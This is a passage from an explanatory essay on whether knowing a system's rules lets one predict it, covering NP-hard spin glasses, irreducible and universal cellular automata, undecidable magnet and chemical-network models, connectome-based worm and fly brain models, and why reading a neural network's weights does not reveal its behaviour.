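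Barahona proved that the three-dimensional problem is NP-hard, and so is the flat one if there is a magnetic field. NP problems are those for which a proposed answer is quick to check. For example, anyone can check whether a proposed state has less than a certain energy by adding up the energies of the pairs. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every NP problem. Nobody has proved that fast methods for NP-hard problems are impossible, and Barahona said only that a fast method was "very unlikely".

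NP-hardness also concerns the worst cases. A three-dimensional magnet in which every pair of neighbours has less energy when aligned is one case of Barahona's problem, and its solution is obvious. A physicist studying a real spin glass may need only a state with nearly the lowest energy. The alloy usually gets stuck in such a state when it cools, so the exact answer may not describe what an experimenter would find. Computer scientists have proved that some questions about neural networks are NP-hard too, and the same cautions apply.

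### Processes without a known shortcut

A *cellular automaton* is a row or grid of cells that all change together in steps, according to the same local rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is black or white, and its next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns black or white to each combination, so there are 2⁸, or 256, of these elementary rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who studied them in the 1980s, numbered them from 0 to 255.

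Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black, and otherwise turns white. A single black cell grows into an intricate pattern of nested triangles, but you can work out a cell's later colour without running every step. After two steps, a cell's colour depends only on the starting colours of the two cells two places away. After four steps, it depends only on those of the two cells four places away, and the same holds for every power of two. A million is the sum of seven different powers of two, so only 128 cells of the starting row affect a cell's colour after a million steps. The cell is black if an odd number of them were black.

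Rule 30 looks no more complicated. A cell takes the colour of its left-hand neighbour if the cell and its right-hand neighbour are both white, and the opposite colour otherwise. Starting from a single black cell, the central cell is black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and so on, with no apparent pattern. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) invited anyone to prove basic facts about this sequence. Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram Announces $30,000 in Prizes in Rule 30 Contest* lists the three questions: whether the sequence ever starts to repeat, whether both colours are equally common on average, and whether finding the *n*th colour takes at least about *n* operations.

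The last question shows that the irreducibility of Rule 30 was then a conjecture, based on many people's failure to find a shortcut. Even a proof would leave room for a large saving, because running the rule directly takes on the order of *n*² cell updates, or a trillion for the millionth colour. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) also argues that simple automata in general are hard to predict, even though nobody has to measure anything, because we don't know whether shortcuts exist or how to search for them systematically.

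### Questions that no program can always answer

Some automata can do the work of a general-purpose computer. The starting arrangement of cells represents a program and its data, and the local rule carries out the calculation. Computer scientists call these automata *universal*. Rule 110 is one, as Matthew Cook proved in a 2004 paper. Another is Conway's Game of Life, which uses a square grid of cells that are alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. All other cells are dead at the next step.

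In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a checker that could do this existed, a programmer could use it to write a new program that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If it does, the new program runs forever, and if it doesn't, the new program stops at once. Given its own text, the new program would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

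Because the Game of Life can run any program, no program can always determine whether a starting pattern on an infinite grid will eventually die out. Running the pattern for a million steps shows whether it dies within that time, but a pattern that is still alive then might die later.

Universality is also a better argument for irreducibility than failed searches for a shortcut. Computer scientists have proved that for certain calculations no method is much faster than the known ones, and a universal automaton can carry out those calculations. Some starting rows are still easy to predict. Under Rule 110, for example, an all-white row stays white for ever.

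In *More Really is Different*, Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) built undecidable questions into a model magnet to strengthen Anderson's argument against constructing the whole from basic laws. Their model is an infinite Ising grid in which the same block of interactions repeats. Spins can carry out a logical operation by settling into their lowest-energy state. For example, if a pair of spins has less energy when they are opposite, a magnetic field that fixes one up makes the other point down. Gu and colleagues designed larger blocks that apply an automaton's rule, copy a value or swap two values. When these blocks tile the grid, each layer represents one step of the automaton. A magnetic field along the first row sets the starting pattern, and the lowest-energy state of the other rows records all the later steps.

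Gu and colleagues then made the copying blocks large enough to dominate the grid. The spins in a copying block are all up or all down, depending on the value it copies, so the fraction of spins pointing up in the whole grid depends on the average fraction of live cells in the automaton. No program can calculate that average for every starting pattern of a universal automaton such as the Game of Life, so no program can calculate the magnetisation of every such grid from its interactions. With other blocks, they made the number of lowest-energy states and the correlations between spins undecidable.

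They concluded that nobody can deduce laws for such quantities from the interactions alone. For at least one grid, no proof of the correct value exists, because otherwise a program could calculate every grid's value by listing all possible proofs and checking them. But the interactions and the field still determine the magnetisation, so Broad's archangel would fail to predict it only if he were limited to finite calculations.

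Real magnets are finite, unlike the grid in the proof, and a computer could in principle compare all the states of a finite grid. But Gu and colleagues argue, much as Anderson did, that physicists need infinite systems to understand real ones. Their proof also implies that no general formula can give the size at which a finite sample's magnetisation becomes close to that of the infinite grid, because a program could use such a formula to choose a large enough sample and calculate the undecidable value. The proof covers only lowest-energy states, though Gu and colleagues expect it to extend to higher temperatures, and there is no evidence that ordinary magnets have interactions arranged like the parts of a computer.

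### Computing with molecules

A well-stirred mixture can store information only in the number of molecules of each species. Soloveichik, Cook and colleagues proved in *Computation with Finite Stochastic Chemical Reaction Networks* (2008) that these numbers are enough for universal computation. They used chemical reactions to imitate a *register machine*, a simple universal computer that stores whole numbers in a few registers. One type of instruction adds 1 to a register. The other subtracts 1 unless the register is at zero, in which case the machine goes to a different next instruction.

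In the chemical version, the number of molecules of a species M represents the number in a register, and a single molecule of S₁, S₂, S₃ or S₄ represents the current instruction. The reaction S₁ → S₂ + M adds 1. Subtraction needs two competing reactions:

S₂ + M → S₃
S₂ → S₄

The second reaction should happen only when no M is left, but it can happen earlier. Slowing it down makes this error less likely but the calculation longer, as *Computing with Chemical Reaction Networks* (2018) explains. If the first reaction is 999 times as fast as the second, each subtraction has a one in a thousand chance of error, and the chance that a thousand subtractions are all correct is only 37 per cent.

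Soloveichik and colleagues therefore made errors rarer as the calculation went on. In their design, the second reaction needs a helper molecule, and an "accuracy" species keeps the helper in an unusable form nearly all the time. With *n* accuracy molecules, the chance of error at each step is roughly proportional to 1/*n*², and each successful subtraction adds one more. The total risk is then roughly proportional to 1/*n*² + 1/(*n* + 1)² + …, where *n* is now the starting number, and this sum never grows much beyond 1/*n* however many terms it has. A large enough starting number keeps the total risk below any chosen level, even in a calculation of unlimited length, but cannot reduce it to zero.

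A fixed list of reactions can thus run any program, so no general method can determine whether a mixture is likely to produce a given molecule. But a method based on a theorem by Karp and Miller can always determine whether the mixture can produce the molecule at all. This is why a mixture that can run any program must have some risk of error. If it could run programs without error, and produced a certain molecule only when a program stopped, the Karp–Miller method would determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved no method can do.

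What a network can compute also depends on what counts as an answer. *Probability 1 computation with chemical reaction networks* (Cummings, Doty and Soloveichik) compares two standards. If the network must reach a state where its answer can no longer change, it can solve only fairly simple problems. If the answer only has to stop changing eventually, with probability 1, some networks can solve problems that no ordinary program can. An observer still cannot use such a network to solve the halting problem in practice, because the observer has no general way to know when the answer is final.

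The universal mixture is also very different from any real flask. Soloveichik and colleagues assumed an unlimited supply of energy and raw materials, and a volume that grows with the number of molecules. That number grows exponentially with the amount of stored information. A register that holds any 100-digit binary number may need about 10³⁰ molecules, which would weigh about 38 tonnes, not counting the solvent, if each were as light as a water molecule. A flask that holds a limited number of molecules has a finite number of states, so with enough time a computer could work out how likely the flask is to produce any given molecule.

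### Which mixtures can a network reach?

The Karp–Miller method determines whether a network can produce at least a given number of molecules of each species. Determining whether the network can reach one exact composition, such as five molecules of A and nothing else, is much harder. Mathematicians study this problem using *vector addition systems*, in which a state is a list of whole numbers and each move adds a fixed list of changes without taking any number below zero. For example, the reaction A + B → C adds (−1, −1, +1) to the numbers of A, B and C. *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Primitive-Recursive in Fixed Dimension* (2019) names molecules in chemical reactions among the things these systems can model.

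Ernst Mayr proved in 1981 that a program can always answer the question, but for decades nobody knew how long it might take. Czerwiński and Orlikowski (2021), in *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete*, settled this by proving a lower limit that matches the upper limit from 2019. Jérôme Leroux independently proved the same lower limit in 2021. The time grows with the size of the problem roughly like the Ackermann function in the worst case. Czerwiński and Orlikowski define this function through a series of functions, each of which repeats the previous one. Repeated doubling gives powers of two, and repeatedly taking powers of two gives a tower of twos, such as 2 to the power of 2².

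| *n* | Doubling (2*n*) | Power of two (2ⁿ) | Tower of *n* twos | Ackermann function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 65,536 | a tower of 65,536 twos |

The problem can be extremely hard even with few species. Czerwiński and Orlikowski showed that the time needed to solve it can grow like a tower of twos for systems with 18 numbers and a finite set of internal conditions. *Improving Reachability in Vector Addition Systems through Pumpability* (2026) notes that three more numbers can replace the internal conditions, for a total of 21. It also reports that exactly how hard the problem is for any fixed number of species is still uncertain.

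These proofs rely on systems in which the number of molecules can become astronomically large partway through, even if it is small at the beginning and end. In a sealed flask, the atoms limit how many molecules can form, so there are only finitely many compositions to search. That search may still be impractical, but the Ackermann function does not describe how much computation it needs.

### Wolfram's conclusion and a reply

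Wolfram argued that irreducible processes are common in nature and that this explains why scientists have had so little success finding theories of complex systems. His argument seems to imply that researchers should run simulations instead of looking for solvable equations. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) replied in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that this argument assumes scientists need to predict every detail. Physicists usually want only coarse-grained information, so irreducibility matters to them only if the coarse-grained behaviour is irreducible too.

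They tested the idea on elementary automata and gave a fuller account in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2005). They divided the row into blocks of equal size and replaced each block with a single coarse cell. Running the original automaton and then coarse-graining had to give exactly the same result as coarse-graining first and then running a new rule on the coarse cells. In symbols, let *F* stand for several steps of the original rule, *G* for one step of the new rule and *C* for coarse-graining. The condition is

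*C*(*F*(*a*)) = *G*(*C*(*a*)) for every starting row *a*

Rule 128 is the simplest example. Under this rule a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now, so every run of black cells loses one cell from each end at each step. Israeli and Goldenfeld used blocks of two and made a coarse cell black only if both cells in the block were black. Suppose ten black cells lie in a row of white ones:

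| Time | Original cells | Coarse cells |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ○● ●● ●● ●● ●● ●○ | ○●●●●○ |
| After one step | ○○ ●● ●● ●● ●● ○○ | |
| After two steps | ○○ ○● ●● ●● ●○ ○○ | ○○●●○○ |

The coarse row has also lost one black cell from each end, as it would in one step of Rule 128. This works for every starting row. Both cells of a block are black after two steps only if the block and the two cells on each side of it, six cells in all, were black at the start. A coarse cell is therefore black only if it and both neighbouring coarse cells were black, which is Rule 128 again. Anyone who wants only the coarse row can run the same rule on half as many cells for half as many steps.

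Most ways of grouping cells fail the test. For example, if a coarse cell were black whenever its block contained a black cell, the rows ●● ●● ●● and ○● ○● ○● would look identical after coarse-graining. But two steps of Rule 128 leave the middle block black in the first row and white in the second, so no rule for the coarse cells could predict both results.

Israeli and Goldenfeld nevertheless found a description that worked for 240 of the 256 rules, including some that behave in complicated ways. Rule 146 produces seemingly random patterns, but if a coarse cell is black only when all three cells in its block are black, the coarse row follows Rule 128. Changing one cell in the original row may alter the detailed pattern over an ever wider area without affecting the coarse row. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic, in which a black cell is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty.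 Counting the cars in each pair of cells gives an automaton with three states, which roughly represent empty road, flowing traffic and a jam.

The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their equivalents under reflection or swapping colours. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that larger blocks would work but did not have the computing power to test this. So their reply does not yet cover Rule 30, Wolfram's favourite example.

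Some of their successes with universal automata are not very informative. In Rule 110, the sequence white, black, white, black, white can appear only in the starting row. If a coarse cell is black for this sequence and white for everything else, all the coarse cells are white after one coarse step and stay white. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this prediction trivial. They did better with a universal automaton designed by Albert and Culik, in which each cell has 14 possible states. One coarse description of it has four states, never changes, and correctly captures three kinds of lasting structure. But Albert and Culik left some entries in the rule table open, and this result depends on how Israeli and Goldenfeld filled them in.

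These examples show that an irreducible system can have a predictable large-scale description, but not that every such system has a useful one. Israeli and Goldenfeld offer a partial argument that many will. The rule for a large block comes entirely from the short rule for single cells, so its enormous table contains many regularities. With blocks of two, about a third of the elementary rules had a two-colour coarse description, whereas only about one in 16 million randomly chosen rules with four colours did. In their experiments, more regular rules were more likely to yield a coarse description, but they could not prove the connection. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) goes further, claiming that irreducibility hampers no science with an empirical basis, because approximate answers are enough. A study of simple automata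 cannot support such a broad claim.

The Game of Life shows that a large-scale regularity can be hard to derive. Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, ran it 3,030 times from different random starting patterns on a grid of 201 by 201 cells whose edges joined up. When between 7 and 70 per cent of the cells were alive at the start, the living fraction was nearly always close to 2.9 per cent after 5,000 steps. When 5 per cent were alive at the start, the living fraction ended anywhere from 0.2 to 2.6 per cent.

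The simplest way to calculate this fraction from the local rule is to assume that each cell is alive with the same probability, independently of the others. That gives a final density of about 37 per cent, more than ten times too high, because living cells form clusters and patterns. Schmickl reports that his own models based on the local rule also failed, while models he fitted to the results of earlier runs succeeded. He suggests that the density may be impossible to explain from the local rule. A few failed models are weak evidence for this, especially since running the local rule produces the right density every time.

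Schmickl's result is compatible with the proof that the average fraction of live cells is undecidable. He used random patterns on a finite grid, whereas the proof depends on infinite grids and allows patterns arranged to run a program. A forecast that 3 per cent of the cells will be alive does not give someone who builds such a pattern the result they want, which is the program's output.

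## Does a full wiring diagram let us predict a nervous system?

A neuron has a voltage across its membrane. Signals from other neurons arrive at its synapses, and each signal pushes the voltage up if the synapse is excitatory or down if it is inhibitory. The pushes add together, but charge leaks through the membrane, so each push fades within a few hundredths of a second. If enough upward pushes arrive close together, the voltage crosses a threshold and the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse to the neurons it connects to. Its voltage then drops back. Some neurons, including many in the visual system of flies, never fire and instead pass on a signal that varies smoothly with their voltage.

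A *connectome* is a map of the connections in all or part of a nervous system. To make one, researchers cut the tissue into thousands of very thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and trace the neurons from one slice to the next. The map shows which neurons form synapses with which others, and how many. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, list what such a map omits or leaves unclear. It does not always show how strongly one neuron affects another, or even whether the effect is excitatory or inhibitory, because some neurons release both kinds of substance. It does not show how quickly a signal acts, or how learning and the animal's condition alter it. It also omits the signals that neurons send to cells they do not touch, by releasing molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid. A connectome therefore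 resembles a list of chemical reactions without rate constants and with some reactions missing.

### The same rhythm from different settings

A small circuit in the nervous system of crabs and lobsters drives rhythmic contractions of the foregut. Its different kinds of neurons fire in bursts in a fixed order. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder used this circuit to find out how precisely a nervous system has to set its synapse strengths and the electrical properties of its cells. Their model had three cells joined by seven inhibitory synapses. They kept the wiring the same and simulated more than 20 million versions in which these values differed. Versions with widely different values produced virtually indistinguishable rhythms.

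*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains this by noting that a circuit has far more adjustable constants than its output has features, so many settings must give nearly the same output. For example, the model of this circuit used in *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* has 31 constants, whereas a handful of numbers can describe when each cell's bursts start and stop.

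Because of this, a model built from averages can fail. Suppose a circuit keeps its rhythm only if the product of two synapse strengths is between 14 and 18. One crab has strengths of 2 and 8, another has 8 and 2, and both circuits work because the product is 16. The average strengths are 5 and 5, with a product of 25, so a model built from them fails. A neuroscientist who measures one synapse in some crabs and the other synapse in different crabs could end up with this model even if every measurement was perfect. Measuring both synapses in the same animal would avoid the mistake.

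Circuits that behave alike can also respond differently to the same change. If a drug adds 2 to the first strength, the product rises from 16 to 32 in the first crab but only to 20 in the second. *Mapping circuit dynamics* points out that experimenters can use such disturbances to reveal differences that don't show in the normal rhythm.

A simulation can show which settings would work without showing which ones crabs have. *Models Wagging the Dog* questioned whether searching a large database of models is enough to learn how animals build their circuits. There is some biological reason to expect the settings to vary, since neurons seem to adjust their ion channels and synapses to keep their activity near a target. *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions* (Grashow, Brookings and Marder, 2010) describes this evidence and tests the idea experimentally.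 The result stated in the title of *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* is more worrying for connectomes. If it holds for other circuits too, a model may depend most on the electrical properties of single cells, which a wiring diagram does not contain.

### Stimulating a worm's neurons one by one

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons, and biologists have studied its wiring diagram for longer than any other animal's. Randi and colleagues tested how well that diagram predicts the spread of signals among the 188 neurons in the head. They genetically altered the worms so that every neuron responded to purple light and glowed when active. Every 30 seconds, they aimed a pulse of light lasting at most half a second at one neuron and observed the others. They recorded 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each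 and covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs, counting each direction separately.

By the study's strict criteria, a signal reliably passed from one neuron to the other in 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to respond than neurons further apart in the wiring. But a large fraction of directly connected pairs reliably showed no response.

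The number of synapses between two neurons describes only the direct route between them, but a signal can also take many indirect routes. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network. They based connection strengths on synapse counts, used gene activity to guess which connections were excitatory, and made standard assumptions about timing. Pairs of neurons with a large predicted response tended to have larger measured responses, but the predicted sizes were less accurate overall than guessing the average response for every pair.

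To find the cause of the mismatch, the researchers first let a computer choose the strength and sign of every connection to fit the measurements, without adding any connections. Agreement improved but remained poor, so wrong strengths and signs were not the only problem. They then repeated the experiment with 18 mutant worms that cannot release certain signalling molecules into the surrounding fluid. Predictions from the wiring were more accurate for the mutants than for normal worms, though still not accurate. For example, a neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, but stimulating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that should not have responded, judging by the wiring. In the mutants, these responses shrank or disappeared. In 53 pairs of neurons, the signal seemed to travel entirely outside the synapses.

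The simulation's assumptions may account for some of the disagreement, but they can't explain the results for the neuron RID or the connected pairs that did not respond. The responses also varied from trial to trial and from worm to worm. The altered worms were less healthy than ordinary ones, crawling at 0.02 millimetres per second instead of 0.15. The experimenters also held them still during the recordings.

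Randi and colleagues tried to predict which neurons would be active together in undisturbed worms. A model built from the measured responses did better than the synapse counts or the wiring-based simulation. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* later compared the groups of neurons that act together in another wiring-based model with groups derived from the atlas of measured responses. The groups differed, but the model and the atlas did not cover exactly the same neurons. The model also leaves out signalling outside synapses.

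### Predicting how a fly eats and sees

The fruit fly's brain has about 400 times as many neurons as the worm, but models based on its connectome have made some impressive predictions. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons, each of which adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. They took the electrical constants from earlier work and classed each neuron as excitatory or inhibitory using a program's estimate of which neurotransmitter it releases. They assumed all synapses are equally strong, so that strength was the only number they had to choose. With the value they picked, about 160 excitatory synapses must act at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

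The researchers chose this value so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 helps to extend the proboscis, the mouthpart a fly feeds with. The link between sugar and feeding was therefore partly built in, but it also depended on the real wiring. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the real connection strengths, but in only one of 100 when the researchers shuffled them.

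The other results were predictions, which they compared with their own and earlier experiments on living flies, in which neurons were recorded or switched on and off.

| Prediction | Cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Known feeding neurons respond to sugar | 10 | 10 |
| Those neurons can activate MN9 on their own | 10 | 8 |
| Neurons known to be necessary for feeding on sugar are necessary | 5 | 3 |
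| Silencing a neuron does or does not reduce the response to water | 11 | 9 |
| Activating a type of neuron does or does not extend the proboscis | 106 | 101 |

The last row is less impressive than it looks, because only 14 of the 106 types made flies extend the proboscis. Answering "no" every time would have been right in 92 cases, or 87 per cent. The model did better, finding ten of the 14 with one false alarm. Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91 per cent were correct, but the figure falls to 84 per cent if this group of 106 is left out.

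Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work suggested that one group of taste neurons attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that activating these neurons would inhibit feeding on weak sugar but would not stop flies from feeding on strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both effects. The model also predicted that a set of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna would not activate a grooming neuron, even though they connect to it directly through 78 synapses. This was also correct. The simulation suggested that three inhibitory neurons were blocking the signal, but experimenters have not yet tested this explanation.

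The errors seem to come from particular omissions. One neuron that the model got wrong probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, but every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so there was no activity to inhibit. Another seems to rely on neuropeptides, small signalling proteins that the model leaves out. The results also depended on assuming that glutamate, which about a quarter of the fly's neurons release, is inhibitory. Making it excitatory instead stopped bitter tastes from suppressing feeding in the model and raised the false alarm rate in the test of 106 types from 1 to 16 per cent.

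Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, found a way to estimate the missing constants without recording any neurons. They modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections, in the part of the fly's brain that detects movement. Because neurons of the same type shared the same constants, only 734 numbers were unknown. They used the methods for training artificial neural networks to teach the model to detect movement in film clips, assuming that the real circuit performs a similar task. They repeated the training 50 times and compared the ten most successful versions with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

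Some visual neurons respond more strongly when light increases and others when it decreases. Together, the ten versions correctly predicted this preference for all 32 neuron types in which experimenters had measured it. Models with random constants also did well, so most of this accuracy came from the wiring and the signs of the connections. Predicting which neurons respond to movement in a particular direction required both the wiring and the training. The trained models correctly identified the two families of neurons that detect moving edges.

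But training could also lead to wrong answers. In real flies, T4c neurons respond to upward movement. In the 50 versions, they responded to upward movement in one group, downward movement in another and neither in a third. These groups had average task errors of 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the correct group's error was less than half a per cent below the downward group's. In the downward group, two types of neuron that feed into T4c also had reversed preferences for light and dark. An experimenter could therefore measure only T4c, discard the wrong versions and get the other two types right as well.

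The fly models look much better than the worm model partly because they were tested on easier questions. Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons across the worm's head. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a neuron would respond at all in two well-studied fly circuits, and they warned that their model's firing rates were unlikely to be accurate. Neuropeptides may also matter more in a worm, which is small enough for molecules to drift across quickly. Other predictions from the fly's wiring have not yet been tested experimentally, such as Seung's inference in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (2024) that six types of visual neuron help the fly to recognise shapes.

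### When a few recordings are enough

Suppose neuron A drives neuron B, which drives neuron C, and an experimenter knows that C's activity is always six times A's. The first connection might double the signal and the second triple it, or the reverse. The wiring and the output are the same in both cases, but B is 50% more active in the second. One recording from B would show which case is true.

In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this problem in much larger networks. They trained a "student" network to reproduce the activity of an artificial "teacher" network, which stood for the real nervous system. The student had the same wiring but different constants for its cells and synapses, like a model built from the connectome alone. The wiring often did not determine how a network performing a particular task would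 behave. But recordings from a small subset of neurons could remove the ambiguity, according to the summary of a talk on the work at World Wide, a site that lists academic seminars.

A wiring diagram helps because it reduces the number of unknowns. In a network of 1,000 neurons, each could connect to any of the others, which gives almost a million possible connection strengths. If the wiring diagram fixes those, and each neuron has two unknown constants, only 2,000 unknowns remain.

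Sparse wiring helps for the same reason. Lappalainen and colleagues trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to recover the activity of their units knowing only which ones were connected. The typical correlation between true and predicted activity was 0.85 when 10 per cent of the possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when 80 per cent did. When they also had rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density.

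These tests are easier than predicting a real brain, because the teacher and the student follow the same kind of equations. If real neurons also communicate by a route that the student lacks, as Randi and colleagues found in the worm, the student may not be able to match the brain with any setting of its constants.

### Claims to have copied a brain

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks, grooms itself and feeds. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. The emulation was based on the model by Shiu and colleagues. Eon had not yet released the part that connected it to the body. Eon said it would emulate a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years.

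Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) describes how the two parts are connected. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events in the virtual world into signals to the model's sensory neurons. It then reads the activity of a few output neurons. One pair controls turning, another type sets the forward speed, and MN9 extends the proboscis. The body has 87 joints, and forward speed alone does not specify how its six legs should move, so something other than the emulated brain has to coordinate the steps.

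Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reported that the model predicted movement with 95 per cent accuracy. That figure matches the model's 101 correct predictions out of 106 about extending the proboscis, but its accuracy across all the tests was 91 per cent. None of the tests involved walking in a virtual body. Shiu and colleagues had compared the model with living flies only on how particular neurons affect feeding and grooming, so the results are good evidence about those circuits and very little evidence about the rest of the brain.

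Realistic movement in a simulation does not show that the wiring diagram explains the movement. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) deliberately joined a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body. They trained an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs, and the simulated fly walked very much like a real one. Worms have no legs, so the worm's wiring could not have produced the walking. The paper calls the model biologically meaningless and presents it as a warning about judging such simulations by how they behave.

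After the Janelia research campus released a connectome of the male fly's central nervous system, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games and controlling a robot. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. Most of these did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of one, in which a fly plays a rhythm game, said it was overtrained on a single piece of music and did not work on others.

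The MICrONS project combined a wiring map of part of a mouse's visual cortex with recordings of activity from nearly 12,000 of its neurons. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities* reports that artificial networks based on this wiring performed better on decision-making tasks than networks without it. This shows the wiring is useful for such tasks, but it does not test whether the networks predict what a mouse's neurons will do. Researchers have also mapped the fly larva's entire brain. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) finds that the number and strength of each neuron's connections govern a model's overall response, while the exact wiring matters for where the inputs go.

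### Missing measurements and too many combinations

The errors in these models came mostly from missing measurements, such as synapse strength or neuropeptide release. A biologist who obtained those measurements could add them and run the model again. Simulating one second of the fly's brain for one input takes only about five minutes on a single processor thread, so the number of possible brain states was not the obstacle.

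When a question involves many inputs or changes at once, there can be too many combinations to test. Randi and colleagues stimulated one neuron at a time, and they note that studying effects that depend on several neurons will require further experiments. The 188 neurons in a worm's head form 17,578 pairs, so stimulating each pair once, every 30 seconds, would take about six days of recording. The million or so groups of three would take more than a year, and there are about 4 × 10⁵⁶ groups of all sizes. Simulations have the same problem. Shiu and colleagues silenced the 200 most active neurons in their model one at a time. Silencing every pair of these neurons would take 19,900 runs, and silencing every group of ten would take about 2 × 10¹⁶.

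Much of that work would be unnecessary if most neurons hardly affected each other. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* suggests that this may be true in the fly. Short paths connect almost any two neurons in its brain, but in a simplified model based on the wiring, small, nearly independent groups of neurons best described the activity. Stimulating one group had little effect on neurons outside it. Such a brain would be nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, but experimenters have yet to confirm this by disturbing real neurons.

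Recordings from the retina offer another way to deal with the combinations, without a wiring diagram. In *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* (2006), Elad Schneidman, Michael Berry and colleagues studied groups of ten retinal cells, fitting a maximum entropy model to the activity of single cells and pairs. A model that treated the cells as independent gave badly wrong frequencies for many firing patterns. The pairwise model captured about 90 per cent of the structure that the independent model missed.

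Ten cells are a fairly easy test, however. If each cell is active in 4 per cent of time slices, independently of the others, three or more are active together in only 0.6 per cent of slices, so a model has few chances to get large groups wrong. With 120 such cells, three or more are active together in 86 per cent of slices.

Tkačik and colleagues modelled groups of up to 120 cells in the salamander retina and found that correlations between pairs of cells were no longer enough to describe groups of 40 or more. They added the probability that a given number of cells are active at once, regardless of which cells. This takes about one extra number per cell, and the resulting model fit the recordings well. For 120 cells it needs roughly 7,400 numbers, compared with about 10³⁶ for a full table of the probability of every activity pattern. The extra numbers are not independent of the pairwise correlations,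 because any change in those correlations also changes how often a given number of cells are active together (*The structured ‘low temperature’ phase of the retinal population code*).

These models predict how often a pattern will occur while the salamander's retina is shown the same kind of film. They do not predict what the other cells will do if an experimenter silences one, since two cells may be active together either because one drives the other or because both respond to the same patch of light.

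## Why does knowing every number in a neural network not tell us what it will do?

An engineer can read every weight in an artificial neural network from a file, record every activation while the network runs, change any number and run it again. The measurements that the worm and fly models lacked are therefore all available, and they are exact. The remaining problem is the number of possible inputs. A black-and-white picture of only 28 by 28 pixels can take about 10²³⁶ forms, and no computer can run a network on all of them.

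### Two networks that pass the same tests

In one of the most common kinds of network, each neuron adds a fixed number, called its *bias*, to the weighted sum of its inputs. The neuron outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Engineers call this last step a *rectified linear unit*, or relu, so relu(3) = 3 and relu(−3) = 0.

Suppose we want a network that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, *x* and *y*, is 1, and outputs 0 if both or neither are. Two neurons are enough, and they can do it in different ways:

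Counting network: relu(*x* + *y*) − 2 × relu(*x* + *y* − 1)
Difference network: relu(*x* − *y*) + relu(*y* − *x*)

| *x* | *y* | Counting network | Difference network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

No single weight in the counting network stands for "exactly one". The weight of −2 gives the right answer only because the first neuron outputs 2 when both inputs are 1, while the second outputs 1. If we multiplied the second neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and changed the −2 to −0.2, the network would still give the same output for every input. Someone who looked up only that weight would learn nothing about the network's behaviour.

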